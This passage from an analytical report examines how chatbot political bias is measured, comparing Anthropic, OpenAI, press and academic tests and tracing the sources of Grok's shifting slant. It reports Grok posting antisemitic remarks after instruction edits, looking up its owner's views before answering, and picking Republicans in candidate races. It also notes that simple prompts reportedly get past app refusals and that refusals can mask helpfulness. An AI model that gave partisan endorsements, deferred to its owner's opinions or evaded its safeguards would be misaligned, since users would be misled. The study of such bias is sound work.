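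The test also recorded how often a model acknowledged the other side's arguments. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its responses and Grok 4 in 34%, although their even-handedness scores were almost the same. Such acknowledgments would help someone who mistakes a persuasive essay for a neutral account, though a speechwriter might not want them.

The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models in the test. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the responses, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. That is less impressive than it looks, because most pairs pass. If 90% of pairs pass, two graders who passed pairs at random at that rate would agree fairly often:

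0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Human raters agreed 85% of the time in a similar evaluation, so people also find these judgements difficult. The two AI graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the task. A lenient grader could therefore give a good score to a chatbot that writes a real speech for the trade unionist but only a polite summary of the debate for the café owner.

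Two speeches can also match in length, tone and evidence even if one lacks its side's best argument. The grader compares the responses only with each other, not with what the café owner's allies would have said. Anthropic says Claude should be able to describe each side's views in ways that side "would recognize and support", but the automated test does not include people from each side to judge whether Claude has done so.

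Scores on this test have since climbed close to the maximum. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's safety and behaviour, gives it 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came mostly from funny stories that argue a political position and from requests to convince the user of something. Mythos 5.1 also refused 2.1% of political requests, down from 5.1%.

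The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 at 99% for even-handedness in October 2026. The website also ran its own test, which deserves some caution because the site is machine-run. It gave 36 pairs of mirrored prompts to Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and two models from other companies. A judge from outside Anthropic found the two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. When the site repeated some of the prompts, it found stronger evidence of uneven answers from GPT-6 Luna than from the one Claude pair it retested.

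A test with 36 pairs can detect a large slant but cannot confirm a score of 99%. A chatbot that treated 8% of all pairs unevenly would still pass all 36 about one time in 20:

0.92³⁶ ≈ 0.05

Scores near 100% also make it hard to tell good models apart, though a stricter paired test can still find differences. Claude Opus 4.7 did well on Anthropic's test but got only about half marks for similar tone and framing on the test by Phan and colleagues. The two scales are not directly comparable, but a model can pass one paired test with responses that a stricter test would rate as uneven.

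### How the same Claude model got two verdicts

The Washington Post and Anthropic both tested Claude Opus 4.8. In the Post's test, 43% of the model's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. On Anthropic's paired prompts, the model maintained "a high level of performance", about the same as Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's system card.

Both results can be right. If a chatbot used its 30 words to argue for a higher minimum wage, the Post would mark the answer as purely left-leaning. Anthropic's grader would still pass the same chatbot's speeches for the trade unionist and the café owner if they were equally good.

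Answer length explains much of the difference. In the rerun of the Post's test, removing the word limit cut Claude's share of purely left-leaning answers by more than half, from 38.0% to 16.7%. The instructions also differed. Anthropic tested the model with its public system prompt, which includes an instruction to be even-handed, while the Post replaced that prompt with its own.

Lack of room does not explain the direction, though. Claude gave 13 purely left-leaning answers in the Post's test, 17 that presented both sides, and none that were purely right-leaning. If it had no lean and simply ran out of words, each one-sided answer would have been as likely to go right as left. All 13 would then go left about once in 8,000 tries:

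0.5¹³ ≈ 0.00012

That estimate is exaggerated, because people in both parties would mostly give the same answer to some of the 13 questions, like the one about conquest. But a short answer makes a model choose what to put first, whereas in paired prompts the user has already chosen the side. The Post's test is therefore better at detecting a mild lean, although it greatly overstates how often a user would get a one-sided answer in an ordinary conversation.

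The paired test is more relevant to someone who mainly wants help with writing. Someone who asks quick questions on a phone, or hears spoken answers, may get answers much closer to the Post's 30 words. A developer correcting a one-platform model would have to run both kinds of test, because training a model to write equally good speeches does not necessarily change which argument it includes when there is room for only one.

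A chatbot could also get a perfect score on the Post's test and still write a weak speech for the café owner. Gemini is the only model that did well on paired prompts, in the Post's count and with readers, and the three tests used different versions of it. Doing well on all three is better evidence of balance than a high score on any one.

### Companies' own tests and an outside audit

OpenAI uses a set of written rules instead of comparing pairs. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. In the neutral question about immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user says the country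 is "being invaded" and asks why the country doesn't use the military.

GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, checked the responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's stance, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. It scored each response from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). OpenAI's earlier models scored at worst 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The scoring is strict enough that even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

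These rules detect some failures that other tests miss. A chatbot that agrees excitedly with both the trade unionist and the café owner could look even-handed in a paired test, but OpenAI would mark it down for amplifying each user's stance. One weakness of the overall score is that it measures the amount of bias but not its direction. OpenAI gives some information about direction separately, reporting that charged liberal prompts made its models less objective than charged conservative ones did.

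OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. "All" includes recipes, homework and computer code. The share among political responses would be:

share of political responses with bias = 0.01% / share of responses that are political

If one response in 100 is about politics, at most 1% of political responses are slanted. If one in 1,000 is, that limit rises to 10%. OpenAI does not publish the share of responses that are about politics, but it acknowledges that the low figure partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

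MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the conservative Media Research Center, disputed OpenAI's conclusion that bias appears mainly when the user's prompt is charged. The group said it got biased answers from neutral questions. In one, it asked the chatbot to say in one word whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that year's government shutdown, and then to explain. The wording is neutral, as the group says, but the format pushes the chatbot to name a party. Two such questions cannot show how common the problem is, but they are a kind of request that a test built around longer, open questions might miss.

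Companies have an interest in getting good results from their own tests. Anthropic's test is easier to trust than most because the company published the prompts and the grader's instructions, and reported that two competitors scored higher than Claude. OpenAI compared only its own models. Both companies also train their models to behave in ways that score well on their tests, so rising scores may partly mean that the models have become better at the test.

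In May 2026, an outside startup, Forum AI, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Forum AI judged that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was nearly 52%.

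The 90% combines failures on facts, bias and sources, so it is not a measure of slant. If 36% of the answers contained a factual error, at least 54% failed only on bias or sources, but the published figures do not separate the two. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. A month later, the Post found the opposite for Grok. Forum AI asked about current news, for which chatbots often search, and the Post asked about lasting policy disputes, so Grok may lean in different directions on different tasks.

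The audit covers how a chatbot chooses sources from the web, which OpenAI deliberately left out of its evaluation. In 35% of answers about foreign policy, the chatbots cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times. ChatGPT did so 51% of the time and Grok 44%. A model that passes every test of its own wording could still give users a slanted account by relying on such sources.

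Campbell Brown, who runs Forum AI and used to manage Meta's partnerships with news organisations, said the model companies are "essentially grading their own homework". Forum AI also used its own AI model to grade the chatbots, although experts in foreign affairs and geopolitics helped to build it. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data. Until outsiders can check the grader's judgements, the audit is useful evidence that the chatbots make many mistakes about elections, but weaker evidence of exactly how biased they are.

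### Pressure from the user

Most of these tests stop after one answer, but real users argue back, and a chatbot that starts out balanced may not stay that way. Vetto runs a benchmark about the 2026 Brazilian election in which an invented user pushes the model to take a side. The user asks for the model's opinion, poses leading questions and makes emotional appeals. To pass, the model must decline to take a side without showing a preference through a sympathetic tone or one-sided wording.

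The benchmark also requires the model to give a principled reason for declining to back a candidate or an economic direction, such as that it does not endorse candidates in any election. Calling politics a sensitive subject isn't enough. A principled reason makes uneven behaviour easier to spot, because a general rule should apply to every candidate.

A good result would show that the model keeps its default stance under pressure, which a system prompt or light post-training might not ensure for a model trained on one platform. It would not show that the model is helpful, because a chatbot could do well by meeting every difficult question with a well-phrased refusal, which would tell someone very little about the candidates. Testers should also record how firmly a model states its positions, because in Khetan and Khetan's role-plays firmness changed much more than which side the models took.

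### A different middle in Denmark

Nearly all of these tests measure slant against American party politics. Anthropic says its evaluation focuses on current debates in the United States. OpenAI started with prompts in American English, though its early results suggested that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere. The Post counted support for single-payer health care as left-leaning, but many conservatives in several other English-speaking countries accept some form of it. A model that serves the whole world may therefore look further left to Americans than to people in other countries.

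A chatbot's measured slant can also depend on the language of the question. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu gave GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. Answers from different models in the same language were more alike than answers from the same model in different languages. A company that reports only an English score therefore gives little information about how its chatbot answers in other languages.

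Stephanie Brandl of the University of Copenhagen and her colleagues tested models on Danish politics in February and March 2026. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* explains that they used candidate tests, questionnaires that parliamentary candidates fill in so that voters can compare their positions. All the models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral, landed in the centre or left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. Researchers in Germany, Norway and the Netherlands have found much the same.

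That matches the American results in direction, but the results of a second experiment were more complicated. The researchers invented voters whose opinions came from real candidates' answers, then asked the chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended three parties far too often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the free-market right. Some models never ranked the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first for any voter. These three parties are right of centre, but Liberal Alliance is too, so a left lean cannot fully explain the results.

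Brandl points out that most chatbots are trained mainly on English-language sources, often American ones, and that nobody knows how accurate they are on Danish politics. A lack of information about Danish parties could produce this pattern without any preference for one side. A model may have learned more about a party with a simple, distinctive programme than about an older party with a broad one, and so recommend the first party more often. Training such a model on more right-wing American posts would not teach it the positions of Danish parties such as Venstre.

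Of these tests, the one with invented voters comes closest to checking whether a chatbot understands people in their own terms. The voters' opinions came from the parties' candidates, so researchers can compare each recommendation with the party whose candidate gave those answers. The two need not always match, because neighbouring parties share many positions. But a chatbot that never puts Venstre first will fail at least some people who share the views of Venstre's candidates.

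## Grok, the chatbot most closely tied to one platform

Grok's results vary a lot from test to test. It leaned right in Forum AI's audit and left in the Washington Post's count of arguments, and an older version did well on Anthropic's test of even-handedness. Grok is the obvious large chatbot to check for a platform's influence, but it is good evidence about one-platform models only if much of its training text came from X and those posts, rather than the owner's other decisions, explain its politics.

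### What Grok learned from

The best public evidence about Grok's training text is a summary that its maker published for the European market. The company, then called xAI, released the first version on 8 July 2026 to cover Grok 4.5. The company, by then called SpaceXAI, added Grok 4.6 in a second version dated 12 August. It made Grok 4.6 by further training Grok 4.5. Both versions give the size of the training text as more than 10 trillion tokens and list publicly available internet data as the primary source, but neither gives the share that came from X.

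SpaceXAI was more open about X in the second version. In July, the company listed "social media posts" among its training text and mentioned X only to say that it leaves out posts by users who have opted out. In August, it named X as a source of text, images, audio and video. It also changed its description of the websites that supplied the most crawled content, which in July had listed research repositories, patent databases and community sites. In August, it gave X as an example, but said only that the largest sites "may comprise" such services.

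X could therefore be one of Grok's largest single sources without supplying most of the text. By the earlier estimate, ten years of X contain little more than 4 trillion tokens of new text. All of it, used once, would make up about 40% of a 10-trillion-token collection, and less of a larger one. For X to supply more than half, the company would have had to train on many posts more than once. The phrase "publicly available" doesn't rule this out, because most posts on X are public too. But nothing in the summary shows that Grok is a one-platform model, and these figures make it unlikely.

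Several sources besides X could also affect Grok's politics. The summary lists licensed datasets, users' conversations with Grok, examples written by the company's staff and text generated by AI models, including Grok 4.3.

xAI has gone to court to avoid telling the public more. California's Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act (AB2013) has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data since 1 January 2026. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains the company's two main arguments. The first is that details of its datasets are trade secrets, so forcing it to publish them takes its property without compensation. The second is that the law compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

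The second argument involves political bias. American courts generally let governments require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. xAI suggests that the disclosures California requires are controversial because concern about biased AI partly motivated the law. Sokhansanj answers that the law requires companies to disclose the sources and technical characteristics of their data, but not to report on bias. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their disclosures without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder to argue that compliance reveals valuable secrets.

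The European summary further weakens the trade-secret argument because it covers much of what California's law requires, including general sources, approximate size, licensed material, personal data and AI-generated text. But a victory for California might reveal little more. The law calls for general sources and a size range, so another list that omits each source's share of the data might well satisfy it.

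### Edits to Grok's instructions

Several of the most visible changes in Grok's political answers followed edits to its system prompt. In February 2025, users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI said an employee had added the line without approval, and removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and it started publishing Grok's prompts.

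The next change to Grok's instructions was xAI's own policy. In early July, soon after Musk complained about the quality of Grok's training data, the company instructed Grok to assume that subjective views in the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

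xAI later blamed an update to the software around the model, which had been live for about 16 hours. The update had brought back old instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to echo extremist posts.

If the company's account is right, the X posts that shaped Grok's answers that day were mainly those it was reading at the time, rather than those it was trained on. The company has reason to blame a small piece of software for its own failure, and Grok must have learned such language somewhere before it could produce it. But the training text stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain why the worst behaviour started and stopped within days.

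xAI released Grok 4 the next day, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Simon Willison reproduced this by asking which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requesting a one-word answer. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction to do this in the prompt. He suspected that the model connected itself with xAI, and xAI with Musk, and took Musk's views as a guide to its own. xAI later gave much the same explanation.

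In this case, when Grok searched X, one account's posts counted for more than everyone else's because the account belonged to the company's owner. A critic focused on the average politics of X's users would have missed this, and balancing the training text would not have fixed it.

xAI responded by changing the instructions again. A version of the prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) tells Grok not to trust the web or X on questions about its own preferences, and to rely on its "own knowledge and values". For controversial subjects that need a search, it asks for sources representing all sides. It also lets Grok ignore a user who demands a partisan answer or a particular format on a subjective political question. A forced-choice test makes exactly that kind of demand, so Grok could score very differently with and without this line.

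### The New York Times's 41 questions

In an analysis published in September 2025, The New York Times measured the overall effect of xAI's changes. It asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions written by the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, the answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. They had moved left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

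The newspaper also described a case in which Musk stepped in himself. On 10 July, Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, Grok named low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite themes, as the biggest threat.

A company cannot redo the pretraining of a large model overnight, so changes this fast must come from later steps. That supports the defenders' claim that a developer can change a chatbot's politics regardless of the text it was trained on. But an instruction to be less politically correct does not specify a position on abortion, and the shift to the left on social issues suggests that the owner had only rough control over the result.

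The pattern also differs from the one in Feng and colleagues' experiments, where training on Reddit posts affected social views more than economic ones. Grok moved most clearly to the right on government and the economy. This hints that its new answers did not come from training on more posts, but only weakly, because Feng and colleagues used much smaller models and a different platform.

Grok has not consistently favored one side since then. *AI's Political Architecture* says that Americans judged it the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025, after Musk's changes. That November, a writer for the conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok had recommended voting for California's Proposition 50, a redistricting measure that Democrats supported. Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Points Out That Elon Musk's "Anti-Woke" Grok AI*, reports that even before the changes,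 Musk's rival Sam Altman had shown Grok choosing Kamala Harris as the better president. Single questions like these prove little, but they show that Grok's marketing is a poor predictor of its answers.

Results for one version of Grok may not hold for a later one. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 in scripted conversations about abortion. By the third message from a user playing a strong liberal, Grok 3 took a position in 56% of its answers and Grok 4.3 in 30%. Their average positions also differed by more than five points on the study's scale.

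### Convovo's 479 races

The strongest evidence that Grok can favour Republicans comes from Convovo, the team of Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh. On 21 October 2026, less than two weeks before the midterm elections, the team asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) describes the method in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, using the team's published code and data. Each question named only the race and told the model to pick one candidate, without hedging or simply listing both sides. Both models could search the web, and the team asked about each race three times.

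| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Chose the Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Refused | 375 | 313 |
| Other answers | 24 | 13 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Larger party's share of two-party choices | 92% Republican | 97% Democratic |

The percentages in the last row leave out refusals and other candidates. As a share of all its answers, Grok chose the Republican 66% of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 75% of the time. A headline such as IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) therefore overstates how often Grok chose Republicans. Grok still leaned heavily Republican, naming about 11 Republicans for each Democrat. GPT leaned even more heavily toward Democrats, naming about 37 for each Republican. The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of the races.

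Ordinary users would not normally have received these recommendations. Convovo tested the models through the programming interfaces developers use to build them into their own products. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI objected that the test did not represent what people experience in ChatGPT. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), Parikh said simple prompts could get past the apps' refusals and produce similar recommendations.

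The two models also used different sources. Antipov (2026), in *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов*, reports that Grok used X as a source for 41% of its answers, a conservative voter guide for 39%, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%. Grok also used non-partisan databases such as Ballotpedia and OpenSecrets. GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. IBTimes UK notes that some of GPT's sources have content partnerships with OpenAI, so business deals may also influence which sources a chatbot uses.

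Grok's searches were more often about immigration, taxes, energy and crime, while GPT's were more often about health care and abortion. A model that compares two candidates on crime may choose differently from one that compares them on abortion, even if both read only fair pages.

Grok's research affected its choices. Begeek reports that Grok usually compared both candidates and chose the Democrat more readily when the Republican faced a serious controversy. GPT sometimes researched only the Democrat.

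### Grok without search

Convovo then switched off search and listed the candidates' names and parties in the question. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, or 92%, compared with 43 for GPT. In an initial run of 30 races, which the team did at the request of the news site TechCrunch, GPT chose the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and refused in five. Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in three.

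Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is largely in its weights, the internal numbers set during training, while Grok's choices depend mainly on its search terms and sources. Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen* attributes the experiment's slant as a whole to the choice of sources and topics. That explanation does not fit GPT, which favoured Democrats about as strongly without search.

Parikh's explanation is plausible for Grok, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because two conditions changed at once. In the first test, Grok could search and had to find out who was running. In the second, it could not search, but the question named the candidates and their parties. A question that asks Grok to choose between a named Democrat and a named Republican looks very much like a request for an endorsement, which developers often train models to refuse. Naming the candidates might have caused many of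 the refusals, and Grok might have refused just as often with search switched on.

The team also asked the original question without search, which changes only one condition. But a model without search may lack information about who is running in a 2026 race, so it could refuse because it has no candidate to name. A more useful comparison would keep the list of candidates in the question and change only whether the model can search.

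The refusals also hide any preference Grok might have had. Its three Democratic choices are too few to show a lean, since a model choosing at random would pick three Democrats in a row one time in eight. And because Grok wrote its own search terms, its training or instructions may have led it to conservative pages. An existing lean could then have affected the answer through retrieval.

Grok may also receive hidden instructions. 林 reports that every request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens that the researchers had not written and could neither read nor remove. That is enough for more than 900 words of English. Parikh thinks the tokens may be instructions, but they could also be technical descriptions of Grok's tools. Nobody outside the company knows whether they mention politics.

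### Adding X to the search

An experiment in Japan isolated the effect of searching X. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (2026), Miyazaki and Hall asked chatbots during the country's 2026 Lower House election which party fictional voters should support. They ran one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, in two versions, one that could search only the web and one that could also search X.

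When X was available, Grok cited it more than any other site, but no party's share of recommendations changed by as much as two percentage points. The conservative Liberal Democratic Party lost 1.4 points and the Communist Party lost 1.0. Reiwa, a party of the radical left, gained the most, at 1.9 points. Overall, the recommendations shifted slightly to the left.

Miyazaki and Hall suggest that X did not push Grok to the right, because it is the most widely used social platform in Japan and candidates from all sides post there. X may affect Grok differently in the United States. But the experiment shows that a chatbot can cite X constantly without its recommendations changing much, so the 41% in Convovo's study does not show that posts on X decided Grok's choices.

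The effect may be small partly because most of the invented voters stated a position on an issue such as nuclear power or defence, which Grok relied on heavily. When voters stated no position, Grok recommended the Liberal Democrats 49.8% of the time without X and 40.7% with it. Each figure rests on only a few hundred answers, so the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that X might matter more when the user gives the model no other basis for its answer, as in Convovo's question.

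The sources Grok uses also seem to depend on what people ask. In *Inside AI’s election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same simple, open question about each of the 35 Senate races daily for the 18 days before the midterms. Grok looked up the candidates, the main issues and how to vote, and the news outlet it relied on most was the New York Times. This ranking covers only news outlets, so X and voter guides may still have been prominent. But if Grok always preferred conservative sources, the New York Times would not have ranked first. Asking Grok to choose a candidate may have led it to voter guides, which recommend candidates.

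### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes, provides evidence about Grok's politics in long articles. xAI launched it in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Two studies published in 2026 compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of politicians, and neither found Grokipedia more neutral.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from governments around the world. Four AI models (Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral) rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The models found bias in 39% of their ratings of Grokipedia and 29.7% of those of Wikipedia. All four found more bias in Grokipedia, including Grok, which found the smallest difference.

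The judges disagreed widely about how common bias is. DeepSeek rated 87% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, so the ranking of the two encyclopedias is more reliable than the 39% figure. The researchers based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy, which might have given Wikipedia an advantage. When they removed the definition and repeated a sample of the ratings, about 86% were unchanged.

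Vlahos and colleagues also matched the politicians to expert ratings of their parties' positions. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians on the economic right and less favourable to social liberals, while Wikipedia tended to favour social liberals. This partly supports Musk's complaint about Wikipedia, but his alternative has a different and stronger slant.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, looked at American politicians in February and November 2026. They used a program that estimates, for each sentence, how likely its author is to support conservatives or liberals. They defined an article's lean as:

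lean = average probability that the author supports conservatives − average probability that the author supports liberals

For example, Wikipedia reports only that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law against most abortions in 2019, while Grokipedia also calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate" in the same sentence. In February, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by an average of 0.126. Democrats' biographies differed little on average, because some leaned further left on Grokipedia and others further right.

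The politicians' voting records in Congress explain much of the pattern. On a scale where liberals have negative scores and conservatives positive ones, the difference between the encyclopedias was roughly:

Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The formula gives a shift of 0.18 to the right for a conservative with a score of 0.5, and 0.07 to the left for a liberal at −0.6. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and does not favour one party.

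The stretch is centred at a score of about −0.3, well within the Democratic range, so a politician with a score of zero shifts to the right by 0.067. Under the formula, every Republican with a positive score also shifts right, while only the more liberal Democrats shift left. Grokipedia seems to exaggerate the differences between politicians and to lean somewhat to the right of Wikipedia.

The program cannot reliably distinguish an author who shares a view from one who only describes it, so an article with more about DeWine's opposition to abortion could score as conservative even if it is fair. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would. If so, Republicans might find Grokipedia's articles on Republican politicians fair, while Democrats would find the same articles one-sided.

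Some entries do not fit that explanation. *What did Elon change?* (2025), which examined an early version of Grokipedia, found that the introduction to the article on Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, highlighted controversies about her. The article on the British politician Keir Starmer included an accusation that Musk had made. The study also found that Grokipedia's entries on American and British legislators tended to cite fewer high-quality sources and more low-quality ones than Wikipedia's.

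Koch and Posztos also checked whether Grokipedia favours politicians whom Musk supports. They compared 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The average shift to the right was 0.172 for the first group and 0.156 for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found no sign of favouritism in those races, though they could not rule out a small effect.

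Neither study traces Grokipedia's slant to X. A model trained on angry partisan posts might well exaggerate the differences between politicians, but so might one trained on newspapers and campaign websites. Koch and Posztos did not have other language models write the same biographies, so it is unclear whether only Grok exaggerates these differences.

### Where Grok's slant could come from

Grok's political lean has varied across tests. It leaned left in the short policy answers the Washington Post tested, but it leaned right when Convovo asked it to choose candidates, and its biographies of Republicans leaned right compared with Wikipedia's. A single cause is unlikely to explain all of these results, and different causes may matter for different tasks.

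X posts in the training text may well have shaped Grok's politics, since the company confirms using them and smaller experiments show that posts can shift a model's politics. But they could push Grok left or right, depending on which years of posts the company used and how much weight it gave them, and outsiders know neither. Convovo's tests don't support the idea that training gave Grok a strong Republican lean, since Grok rarely chose anyone without search.

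Text from the wider web is a simpler explanation for Grok's left-leaning policy answers. Models from OpenAI and DeepSeek leaned the same way in the Washington Post's test, and neither company owns X. All of these developers rely heavily on public web text, and the collections they use probably lean left. This shared text may have affected Grok's default opinions more than ownership of a platform did.

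Other models' outputs could have strengthened that lean. In December 2023, an early Grok refused a request, citing OpenAI's policies, and xAI said it had accidentally picked up ChatGPT's writing from the web. The company also deliberately generates training text with AI. The July summary attributes this text to internal models, while the August one mentions "other models" without naming them. No published test has measured whether this text passed a slant on to Grok.

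Post-training almost certainly affects Grok's behavior, because it does so in every chatbot researchers have studied closely. It could explain why Grok refused so many of Convovo's questions, and some of the differences between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. But SpaceXAI has not published the ratings and examples it uses, so outsiders cannot separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining or hidden instructions.

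The evidence for instructions is better because Grok's answers changed within days or hours of edits to its prompts, far too quickly for new pretraining to be the cause. Instructions probably account for much of the move to the right in the summer of 2025, and xAI blamed them for the antisemitic posts. They explain less about 2026, because nobody outside the company knows what the extra 1,240 tokens contain.

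Retrieval is the leading explanation for Grok's Republican choices in Convovo's test. Instructions and training can also influence Grok's choices through retrieval, because they affect what it searches for and how it uses the results. X's role is uncertain. Posts on X appeared in many of the answers, but a conservative voter guide appeared almost as often, and adding X changed little in the experiment in Japan.

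Researchers could learn more by asking Convovo's question with the candidates always listed, in three versions: no search, web search without X, and web search with X. If Grok refused in all three, the list of names would explain the refusals. If it chose Republicans in both versions with web search, the lean would not depend on searching X. If it chose them only when it could search X, critics would have much stronger evidence that the platform shapes its answers. Only SpaceXAI can run the matching test for pretraining, by training a second copy of Grok without posts from X.
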